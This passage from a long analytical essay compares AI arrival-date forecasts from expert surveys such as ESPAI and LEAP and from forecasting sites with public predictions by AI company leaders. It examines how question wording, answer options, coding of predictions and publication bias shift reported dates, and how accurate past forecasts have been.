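| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

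The FAOL date of 2110 comes from Adamczewski's table and differs slightly from the published 2116. His combined date of 2073 is 26 years later than the well-known 2047, although both use the same survey. The combined date is a compromise between two contradictory sets of answers, and a reader who thinks one question is better has no reason to accept it. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining the answers is an improvement, and he has very low confidence in his choice of medians over means. He would rather people quote two points, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, than any single year.

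He argues for combining them because readers will otherwise pick the date they prefer. He looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that surveys also have a recording problem. If writers repeat only the earlier of two survey dates, survey dates will look closer to those in public statements than they are.

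### What counts as human-level

The surveys that AI Impacts used in 2015 also had different milestones, and the more demanding ones generally had later medians. The median was 2035 for AI that matches people at science and engineering (Kruel), 2040 for passing the Turing test, at least 2056 for simulating every aspect of human intelligence, and 2085 for a functional equivalent of the brain (Bainbridge).

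Bainbridge's date may be late because his question was stricter or because he asked different people. His respondents were technology experts who mostly worked outside AI, while the other surveys' groups included many AGI researchers. A handful of surveys is too few to separate the two explanations.

Later surveys make the effect of the definition a little clearer. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The medians ranged from 2040 to 2050. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues based HLMI on this definition but made it stricter by changing "most human professions" to "every task" and requiring machines to be better and cheaper than people, not just as good as a typical person. They expected the looser wording to produce earlier dates, and their date, 2061, was 11 to 21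 years later than Müller and Bostrom's medians.

In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked other experts a question almost identical to the HLMI one. AI experts gave a median of 2061 and robotics experts 2065, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues compared with 2057 for the 2016 ESPAI respondents. Different groups gave similar dates when the wording was nearly the same, which supports the idea that the definition caused much of the difference from Müller and Bostrom's polls, although two of those polls had only 29 and 26 respondents.

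The definition also seems to affect the dates that skilled forecasters give. The XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, included superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. A survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or something comparably profound. Superforecasters gave this only a 13% chance by 2070. The survey took place under different conditions, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

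Public speakers often choose milestones that are less demanding than HLMI. Musk's is digital work, for example, and Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. These choices alone could make public dates earlier than survey dates.

But this explanation doesn't fit all of the 2015 comparison. Most of the statements from AI researchers were replies to Kruel, so they used his milestone, which is narrower than fully human-level AI. That could help explain why Bainbridge's survey and AI@50 gave later dates than public statements. For AGI-09, the difference in milestones could have had the opposite effect, because some respondents may have had an easy version of the Turing test in mind. A harder question might have made their median later and the gap wider.

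The conditions attached to a survey question can also hide part of the gap between survey answers and public statements. Kruel and FHI told respondents to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress, which should make the survey dates earlier. Someone writing a book or an article need not make that assumption.

Nobody appears to have sorted the statements in the MIRI dataset by milestone. Until someone does, differences in definition remain a plausible cause of part of the gap, but there is no reliable estimate of how much they explain.

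### Answer options

A list of possible answers can move a date even when everyone understands the question the same way. In Michie's 1972 poll, experts who expected AI in 30 or 40 years had to round to 20 or 50, and the median answer was 50 years.

The size of the effect depends on how people rounded. If everyone chose the nearest option, and the 20 experts who chose 50 had estimates spread evenly between 35 and 50 years, the median would be about 46 years. If instead everyone with an estimate above 20 rounded up, and the estimates were spread evenly between 20 and 50, the median would be about 42. So the missing options probably made the median four to eight years too late. The error could be larger if the experts' estimates were bunched just above 20.

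Having to choose from a list of answers could make survey dates differ from those in public statements, because public speakers have no such list. Michie's poll is not in the 2015 comparison, but AI@50 and Klein's survey also reported their results in broad ranges. Broad ranges do not always make dates later, since the AI@50 median is 2056 or later.

Examples can have an even larger effect than answer options. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. When the question included examples of very unlikely events, the estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million. The participants were not AI experts and were estimating risk, so the result is weak evidence about the size of any effect on arrival dates.

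### Predictions that AI will not arrive

How predictions are recorded can change their median date. The main problem is the omission of reverse predictions, which say that AI will not have arrived by some date. AI Impacts counts this omission as a publication bias, so it is part of what the gap is supposed to measure, whereas wording is not.

Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a public bet on the statement "By 2029 no computer – or 'machine intelligence' – will have passed the Turing Test." Kapor bet that it was true and Kurzweil that it was false. The original MIRI dataset listed Kurzweil as making a prediction but left out Kapor, so it included only the earlier of the two expectations.

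AI Impacts' later coding gives Kapor a maxIY of 2029 but no minPY. The comparison with surveys used only minPYs, so a person like Kapor can be in the dataset without affecting the result. Ranking him as someone with an unknown date after 2029 would be better.

Another group in the original dataset had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The compilers recorded each "within 70 years" as a prediction of 70 years and ignored the other answers. This can make the median too early or too late. If ten people expected AI in 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 years, their median would be 55 years, but this method would record seven predictions of 70 years and give a median of 70.

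- If someone asks them about 30 years, three people say yes. The record then contains three predictions of 30 years, which is 25 years too early.
- If the question is about 70 years, seven people say yes. The record contains seven predictions of 70 years, which is 15 years too late.

In both cases, the recorded median is the number in the question. AI Impacts says it has at least partly corrected such errors in the edited dataset.

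Some reverse predictions are harder to recover because nobody writes them down. AI Impacts imagines ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of this century. Suppose they write just before the century begins and expect AI in 2005, 2015 and so on up to 2095. Their median is 2050. The five who expect AI before 2050 mention it because it will be part of the world they describe, and the other five leave it out. A researcher who collects predictions from the books finds only the five earlier dates, which have a median of 2025.

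That makes the recorded median 25 years too early, even though every author is honest and every book was published. Even if only the two authors with the latest dates say nothing, the median of the other eight is 2040, which is still ten years too early.

Coding also affects the date. If the five authors who mention AI write only that it will arrive "before 2050", each statement has a minPY of 2050, so the median is also 2050, which happens to be right.

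A survey avoids this problem by asking everyone. Even a respondent who answers "never" stays in the results, as the 100 million years in the ESPAI data show. But the omission of late dates could have affected only part of the 2015 comparison. About 27 of the 41 recent public statements were replies to Kruel, who asked each person for a date, so people who expected a late date probably gave one. The omission could have affected the other 14 or so, but nobody knows how many people with later dates stayed silent. The MIRI dataset contains many very late predictions, so the omission was far from complete.

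### The effects beside a gap of a decade

AI Impacts was wrong to assume that only publication bias could make survey dates differ from those in public statements, because wording alone can move a date by several times the gap it measured between them. But the largest known effects come from questions that AI Impacts first asked in 2016, so they cannot have caused a gap it measured in 2015. The effects that could have affected that gap are smaller or unmeasured, and some would have made it look smaller than it was.

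| Effect | What it does to the gap | Size, beside a gap of a decade or less | Role in the 2015 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The survey asks about every job instead of every task | Widens it | 69 to 104 years | None |
| The survey asks for probabilities instead of years | Widens it | 17 years between the two methods, or 7 in the combined date | None |
| An analyst combines HLMI and FAOL | Widens it | 26 years | None |
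| Writers quote HLMI and leave out FAOL | Narrows it | Up to 69 years | None |
| The survey's milestone is stricter than the speakers' | Widens it | Perhaps 11 to 21 years | Possible for Bainbridge and AI@50, but unmeasured |
| The survey's milestone is easier, or it rules out catastrophes | Narrows it | Unknown | Possible for AGI-09, FHI and Kruel |
| The survey has few answer options | Widens it in Michie's poll | Probably 4 to 8 years | Possible for Klein and AI@50, in either direction |
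| A coder leaves out explicit reverse predictions | Depends on the year in the question | 25 years too early or 15 too late in the examples | Found in the original dataset and at least partly corrected |
| Authors with late dates do not mention AI | Widens it | 25 years in the ten-author example, or 10 if only two are silent | Possible for about 14 of the 41 recent statements |
| A coder records the minPY instead of the speaker's 50% year | Narrows it | Unknown | Likely for about half of the recent statements |

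## Company leaders, researchers and forecasting panels in 2025 and 2026

Recent statements and surveys are easier to compare than the ones AI Impacts had in 2015, because their exact wording and dates survive. Leaders of the biggest AI companies have mostly predicted human-level AI by about 2030, while the median dates in two large expert surveys are 2042 and 2050. That difference is bigger than AI Impacts' estimate of a decade or less, but it comes from comparing four executives with hundreds of researchers, economists and policy specialists, who are not similar groups.

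### What company leaders have said

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. In March Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected AI systems to have the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also said in January that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

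Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more cautious. In August 2025 he said that a system with all human cognitive capabilities might arrive in five to ten years, possibly closer to five. The same month, an X user wrote that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, and Musk, who also leads the AI company xAI, replied that the estimates were "about right".

Amodei's sentence gives a minPY of 2027 and Altman's gives 2029. Hassabis's gives 2035 at the latest, but he said "maybe", so he may not have thought arrival by then more likely than not. Musk's minPY is 2027 if a coder uses his August 2026 post about digital work, or 2030 if the coder uses his statement about all jobs. The median for the four leaders is 2028 if Musk's year is 2027, and between 2029 and 2030 if it is 2030.

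Most of the quotations come from a list that the organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) compiled in 2025 to contrast with their own results, so the four people and their statements are not a random sample. The organisers' summary says that company leaders expect human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. This omits Hassabis's range of 2030 to 2035, the latest of the four, although his statement is on the list.

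Other public commentators on AI give later dates. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The author thinks today's systems are clever enough for most of this work but too confused and too poor at acting independently to do it, and that these weaknesses are shrinking quickly. Progress could slow if computing power runs short around 2028 or if AI systems cannot keep learning on the job. The chance given to dates after 2045 mostly reflects the possibility that the author is wrong about everything.

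### What the experts answered

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the fourth round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) as showing AI "sooner than we thought". The survey's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 round. Its date for full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation, is 2098, 18 years earlier. The two dates remain 56 years apart, and according to Portfolio, AI Impacts still can't explain the gap.

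AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It then removed nearly a quarter of the respondents because it had invited them by mistake. Its *FAQ* describes the rounds as very similar in method, which makes it more credible that the move from 2047 to 2042 reflects a real change of opinion.

AI Impacts published the survey answers 21 months after collecting them. The date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved five years earlier in about 14 months, and at that pace a repeat survey in the spring of 2026 would have given about 2036. At the much slower pace of 2016 to 2022, it would still have given about 2042. The survey's age could therefore explain six years of the gap between its date and company leaders' latest statements, or almost none of it.

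LEAP works differently. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict events, has surveyed the panel every month since June 2025 and plans to continue through 2028. It chose the members for their standing instead of writing to everyone who had published at certain venues. At the start there were 339 experts:

- 119 people who work on AI policy;
- 76 computer scientists, more than half of them professors;
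- 76 people from industry, 20 of whom worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia;
- 68 economists, most of them professors.

The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In the first three rounds, participants wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters when AGI would arrive. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

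Those dates assume that more than half of LEAP's members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Panelists first gave the probability of this, and the median was 80% in both groups. They then gave the year in which they expected it. Under that assumption, the median expert forecast a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

To remove the condition, the conditional probabilities have to be multiplied by 0.8:

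chance by 2050 = 0.8 × 50% = 40%

chance by 2065 = 0.8 × 75% = 60%

An unconditional 50% falls about halfway between them, around 2057. This is approximate because the median 80% and the median 2050 may not come from the same person. Still, quoting 2050 as the year by which experts give AGI an even chance probably makes them sound about seven years more optimistic than they are.

The panel may also agree that AGI has arrived only some time after it does. If AGI arrives in 2045 and half the members dispute it for three years, the correct answer to LEAP's question is 2048. A footnote in the same post adds to the confusion by defining the milestone as AI that exceeds "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is harder than beating nine professionals out of ten.

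### Which dates can be compared

The table lists the public statements first, then the surveys. The last three surveys appear again later, where they help separate the effect of the people from the effect of the format.

| Source | When | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 |
| Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI, with no definition in the sentence | Probably by January 2029 |
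| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | All human cognitive capabilities | Maybe 2030 to 2035 |
| Musk, xAI | August 2025 | AI and robots have replaced all jobs | 2030 |
| Musk, xAI | August 2026 | Everything digital, at a superhuman level | End of 2027 |
| *My AI Opinions* | Undated | Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 |
| ESPAI, HLMI question | December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2042 |
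| ESPAI, FAOL question | December 2024 | Every occupation fully automatable | 50% by 2098 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, and most panelists agree | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus forecasters | December 2024 | Four tests, including robotics | 50% by 2031 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AGI, apparently with a 90% threshold | Half of the answers between about 2032 and 2037 |
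| Cybernews survey | October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks, as well as a well-trained person | Median answer of 3 to 5 years, or about 2029 to 2031 |

Altman's date is hard to compare with any survey because his sentence does not define AGI. Amodei's date is easier to compare. He spoke about a month after ESPAI's respondents answered, so news about AI can explain very little of the 15-year gap between his date of 2027 and the survey's 2042. Wording can explain more of the gap, because Amodei's "almost all" is easier to satisfy than the survey's "every", and he left out the survey's condition about cost.

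Musk's reply about jobs gives a date 68 years earlier than the researchers' date for FAOL, and the difference in wording does not explain the gap. His milestone is stricter, because it requires AI and robots to have replaced all workers, while FAOL requires only that replacement be possible. A stricter milestone should have a later date. He may not have thought hard about a short reply to a stranger.

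*My AI Opinions* and LEAP are the public statement and survey that match most closely. Both ask when AI will be able to do non-physical work, and both allow it to fall short on some of that work. The blogger's date of 2034 is 16 years earlier than the experts' 2050. But it is one person's date, and LEAP's standard is stricter because it covers every non-physical occupation and compares AI with unusually good professionals.

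LEAP's date for its milestone is eight years later than ESPAI's date for HLMI, although LEAP's members answered 16 months after ESPAI's, when AI was more capable. LEAP's milestone should arrive no later than HLMI, or only slightly later, because machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people would also do nearly all office work. The panelists' professions probably don't explain the gap, since LEAP's computer scientists and economists gave similar forecasts. A more likely reason is that LEAP asked about occupations and about the panel's agreement. ESPAI's respondents also gave late dates when asked about occupations.

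LEAP also asked when AI would be able to complete long software tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of such tasks by how long a human expert would need to do them. The median LEAP expert expected AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Company leaders give similar dates for AGI. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how long AI will take to progress from a day's programming to every office job, which the experts expect to take about 20 years.

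LEAP members' views of AI's probable impact by 2040 changed little in nine months. They rated that impact in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The ratings measure impact, not arrival dates, but their stability makes it less likely that a delay of a few months between a statement and a survey explains a difference of 15 years.

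### The "rapid progress" scenario

LEAP's organisers compared their panel with company leaders in their first report, in November 2025, and concluded that the median expert expects much less progress than the leaders do. They contrasted the median expert's forecast that the number of white-collar jobs in the United States would grow by 2% by 2030 with Amodei's statement that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Amodei said only that this could happen, and an expert who expects 2% growth may also think mass unemployment possible.

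The organisers used three scenarios for the end of 2030 to cover general capabilities. In the "rapid" one, which they said matched some of the leaders' claims, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The report first listed the average expert's probabilities as 23% for this scenario and 28% for the "slow" one, which leaves 49% for the "moderate" one.

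LEAP asked its members what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for actual progress. Their answers were therefore forecasts of votes, not probabilities, as Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. For example, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

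Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 40% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, 5%. Her average forecast of the vote is

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 5% = 39%

which is very close to her probability. But she might instead write down the result she considers most likely, which is 5%. The same belief then produces two completely different answers, and the wording of the question does not tell her which to give.

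Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, defended the design because it lets the organisers reward good forecasts. In 2030 they can count votes, but nobody can directly observe whether progress was "rapid". Murphy still thought the results could serve as probabilities that a scenario would match best, but agreed that the report had to include that qualification. By 2 December the Forecasting Research Institute had gone further, revising the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will consider the rapid scenario the closest match.

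The answers to the later AGI question are another reason not to treat the 23% as a probability. With the condition removed, the median expert gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. A system that did everything in the rapid scenario would be close to AGI, though not quite the same, and it would exist nine years sooner. Part of the mismatch may be because the 23% is an average and the 20% comes from medians.

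Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can unload a dishwasher. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did not expect such robots until 2032. The list of scenarios had no option for stagnation, which may have led respondents to treat considerable progress as the minimum.

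Murphy replied that someone who expected stagnation could still pick "slow" as the closest match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. That reasonably explains what the answers mean, but the list may still have anchored them. Only a second version of the question with a lower starting point could measure this effect. If the list did push answers up, the experts' views are further from the company leaders' than the report suggested, so this flaw would not have created the contrast.

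People can also misstate survey results when they repeat them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of LEAP's experts gave an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem (a famous open question in mathematics) by 2040. LEAP had asked whether AI would *substantially assist* in solving one, so the review makes the experts sound more optimistic than they were.

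### Changing who answers

The survey format alone does not explain late dates, because a survey of a different group produced earlier ones. In February 2026, leaders and prominent thinkers from the AI safety community answered a survey connected with the Summit on Existential Security, and 59 agreed to have their answers shared. One reader estimated from the published charts that half of them expected AGI to have a 50% chance of arriving by a year between about 2032 and 2037. The middle of that range is roughly 15 years earlier than the median date from LEAP's experts, who answered two to three months later.

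So a survey can produce early dates when it goes to people who expect AI soon. The safety leaders belong to a community that exists partly because its members think dangerous AI may be close, and that belief may be why they were at the summit. The 59 who agreed to share their answers could also differ from those who refused. But selection may not explain the whole 15-year gap, because the safety leaders did not answer LEAP's question, which involved a 90th-percentile professional and a vote among panelists.

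Readers disagreed about why the answers were so close together. By contrast, the middle half of the answers in the 2023 round of ESPAI ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. One reader thought that replacing "all" tasks with a more practical "90%" had removed most of the disagreement. Another thought the surveys had reached different people. LEAP's result favours the second view, because its definition also has a 90% threshold and its experts still gave a median of 2050, though its other strict requirements could also explain the late date. A third possibility is that safety leaders read one another's forecasts and have converged.

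In December 2024, while ESPAI's respondents were giving answers that produced a date of 2042, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2031, based on more than 1,000 forecasts. These forecasters had no company to promote, but they had chosen to answer a question about AGI and seem unusually interested in AI. The 11-year gap between the two dates is about as large as the one AI Impacts estimated in 2015. However, the milestones differ, because Metaculus required robotic skills but did not require AI to do every task or to work independently for long periods.

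Skilled forecasters with different levels of interest in AI also disagree. In 2022, 33 superforecasters using the Metaculus definition gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030. Interest in AI explains only some of the difference, because ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts and Samotsvety's own dates had moved considerably earlier since 2022. The forecasts also don't show whether people interested in AI know more or were just more optimistic to begin with.

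Within LEAP, where everyone answers the same questions, forecasts differ little by profession. The organisers compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs on questions about AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20, and because the same people answered many of the questions, 32 is not clearly more than that. In the organisers' view, this challenges the popular belief that AI company employees are more optimistic than other experts.

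LEAP's published comparison can't rule out that staff at the leading companies expect AI in half the time others do, because only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at those companies. Suppose those 20 expected AI in 12 years and everyone else in 24, with the same spread of opinion as in the earlier illustration (s = 0.8). The median for all 76 would be about 20 years, and a comparison with another group of the same size, whose median was 24, would detect the difference only about one time in five. The executives who run the leading companies might also expect AI that soon even if their staff don't.

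The Cybernews survey is the clearest case of researchers giving dates like those of company leaders. Almost half of the respondents said AGI already existed or would exist within two years, and Playtech reports that another 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median date is therefore about 2029 to 2031. Yet 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and only 3.9% thought it impossible.

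Like ESPAI, Cybernews surveyed people who had contributed to AI research, but it included preprint authors. It ran its survey 22 months later and asked about an easier milestone. With so many differences, the results can't show why Cybernews's date is 11 to 13 years earlier than ESPAI's.

### Keeping the speaker the same

Comparing one person's dates for different milestones removes differences between people. Musk named the end of 2027 for all digital work and accepted 2030 for the replacement of all jobs, so his date for the harder milestone was about three years later. In ESPAI, the date for every occupation was 56 years later than the date for every task, though different respondents answered the two questions. If Musk meant both dates seriously, he either expects robots and employers to catch up remarkably fast or pays little attention to the difference between the milestones. He made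 the two statements a year apart, so he could also have changed his mind.

*My AI Opinions* puts the milestones much further apart. Its median date for AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034, and it gives a 50% chance that AI will actually do half of them less than ten years after that. Adding the two medians, a rough method, gives about 2044. A journalist could honestly report either year as the forecast for when AI will transform office work, depending on whether "transform" means that AI can do the jobs or that it does them.

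Astral Codex Ten's date of 2034 allows a small check on whether volunteered dates differ from survey dates within one community. The blog has many connections with people who work on AI safety, and its date is within the range of 2032 to 2037 that covers half of the safety leaders' answers. The definitions also seem similar. This comparison shows no gap between a public statement and a survey of similar people, but one blogger can't establish that there isn't one.

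A title that names one year, such as *AI 2027*, can leave out a much wider forecast range. In January 2026 Kokotajlo gave artificial superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. His colleague Eli Lifland's range was 2028 to 2165. In November their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published an update whose title, listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), includes the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

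None of these comparisons uses a public date and an anonymous answer from the same leader, so they can't show whether leaders' public dates differ from what they believe. LEAP could come close by comparing the answers of its members from the leading AI companies with their public statements about the same milestone.

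## Whether surveys have been more accurate than public statements

In 2015 AI Impacts concluded from the gap that surveys "should be trusted more relative to statements", though it acknowledged that other considerations might matter. Old predictions of human-level AI support this conclusion, but recent predictions about particular abilities don't clearly support it, because surveys have mostly given dates that were too late and public statements have mostly given dates that were too early.

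### Why the gap cannot settle the question

Suppose the median date is 2040 in public statements and 2050 in surveys. The statements will have been closer if AI arrives before 2045, and the surveys if it arrives later.

AI Impacts' advice depends on its view that predicted dates tend to be too early. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that the optimism of people who become experts moves dates earlier by around two decades, and that publication bias moves the dates in public statements earlier by less than another decade. On that view, surveys of these experts are more accurate than their public statements, but survey dates are still about 20 years too early and public dates nearly 30.

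Public statements could be more accurate than surveys if researchers as a group underestimate progress. For example, if their survey median were 15 years too late and publication pressures made public dates ten years earlier, the statements would be only five years too late. We can only tell which source is more accurate by comparing both with outcomes.

### Arrival dates that have passed

In the MIRI dataset, the seven AI researchers who made public predictions before 2000 gave a median date of 1988. AI Impacts marks this figure as noisy because the group is so small. In Michie's 1972 poll, 37 of the 63 experts gave dates of 2022 or earlier. Few people would say that human-level AI existed by then, so 59% of the answers were too early. The other 26 experts chose "more than 50 years" and were right.

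Grace wrote in January 2015 that almost three quarters of the poll's answers could still turn out to be right. That share fell to 41% once 2022 had passed. Even so, the poll's median did far better than the early researchers' public statements. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, the statements' date of 1988 would be 42 years too early, and the poll's date of 2022 would be eight years too early.

Part of that difference comes from timing, since the early researchers made most of their predictions very early. But the people who volunteered dates before 1980 were also unusually optimistic. By 2010, all six of their dates had passed, compared with 17 of the 63 dates (27%) in Michie's poll.

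Until AI arrives, this record can only count against dates that have already passed. A group whose members all answered "the year 3000" would have no errors so far. The 2016 ESPAI respondents, whose median was 2061, may turn out to have made a bigger mistake than Michie's experts did.

For a similar reason, a collection of failed predictions is a poor guide to how people predict. Armstrong and Sotala found that failed predictions looked much like the whole dataset, and inferred that recent predictions were probably flawed in the same way. AI Impacts objected that failures include too many short-range predictions. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predicted dates have passed. Ten-year predictions make up half of those six failures but only a third of all the predictions.

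### What the early optimists really said

The best-known early predictions also make the public record look more extravagant than it was. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the original sources for Coefficient Giving's review of past forecasts. He concluded that AI hype peaked from 1956 to 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate the hype behind some of the famous quotations.

Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, some problem solving and services that involve meeting face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI. But these exceptions soften Simon's forecast about employment more than his claim about what machines would be able to do, because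 people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even when machines are better at all of them.

The other famous example is probably not a real prediction. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it. A colleague who had spent time with the reporter said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot which could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the moon for months.

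Some of the optimism was real, however. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The early speakers look more reasonable without the dubious quotations, but their predictions were still wrong.

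Muehlhauser also notes that most early AI publications gave no dates, perhaps because sceptics had less reason to write about timing. That would make Michie's poll more representative of the field than the published predictions. But Muehlhauser's sources agree that by the early to mid 1970s most researchers were discovering how hard the problem was. The experts polled in 1972 had seen more disappointments than Simon had in 1960, and their later dates may partly reflect that experience.

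### Nearer milestones

ESPAI also asks when AI will be able to do narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, and many of these dates can already be checked. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the 2016 survey's 32 milestones as of 2023. By his count, the experts' median date was too early for six and too late for six. They had expected AI to write a high school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did.

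The 2022 survey did much worse on the same list. AI had reached nine of the milestones by the time Alexander graded them, all before the experts' median dates. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached that soon.

The count of nine early milestones and none late is weaker evidence against the survey's accuracy than it seems. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so in 2023 a milestone could only be early or still undecided. Three of the nine had happened before the survey, and some respondents may have misunderstood questions about things AI could already do. ChatGPT is the better test because it came out three months after the survey closed and reached five new milestones, which the experts had expected to take between four and ten years.

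Alexander suspects that respondents often pick a number of years away that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for a typical milestone moved about three years later. It would have stayed the same if respondents had kept to a fixed date, and moved six years if they had kept to a fixed number of years away. People who answer this way will give dates that are too late whenever progress speeds up, and the 2016 respondents' success may have been partly luck. The order in which the 2022 experts expected AI to reach the milestones barely correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

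ESPAI's respondents have revised their arrival date in the same direction. Portfolio notes that they expected HLMI in 45 years in the 2016 survey and in 18 years in the 2024 survey. If the 2024 forecast is right, the 2016 forecast was 19 years too late. But the 2024 respondents could be overreacting to recent successes, and AI Impacts itself sees little reason to consider the survey's forecasts highly reliable.

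LEAP's experts also underestimated progress on a test of difficult programming problems, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

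GPT-5.2 earned that score on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The benchmark's problems change, so the same system might do worse on a later set. A reader of the institute's post also pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that four earlier models had solved three between them. A system that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in twenty. The score could therefore be due to luck, but that is unlikely. Luck becomes a more likely explanation when many models take the test and only the best score counts.

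Other solicited forecasts have erred in the same direction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters in 2021 expected the best model to score 12.7% by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition math problems, but it scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. AI experts underestimated progress by even more.

### Forecasts for 2025

A survey of people who expect AI soon gave more balanced results. At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast how AI would change during the year. The website AI Digest had recruited them, mainly through X and its own newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. The research group Epoch AI reviewed their answers.

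| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% | Too high |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
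| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |

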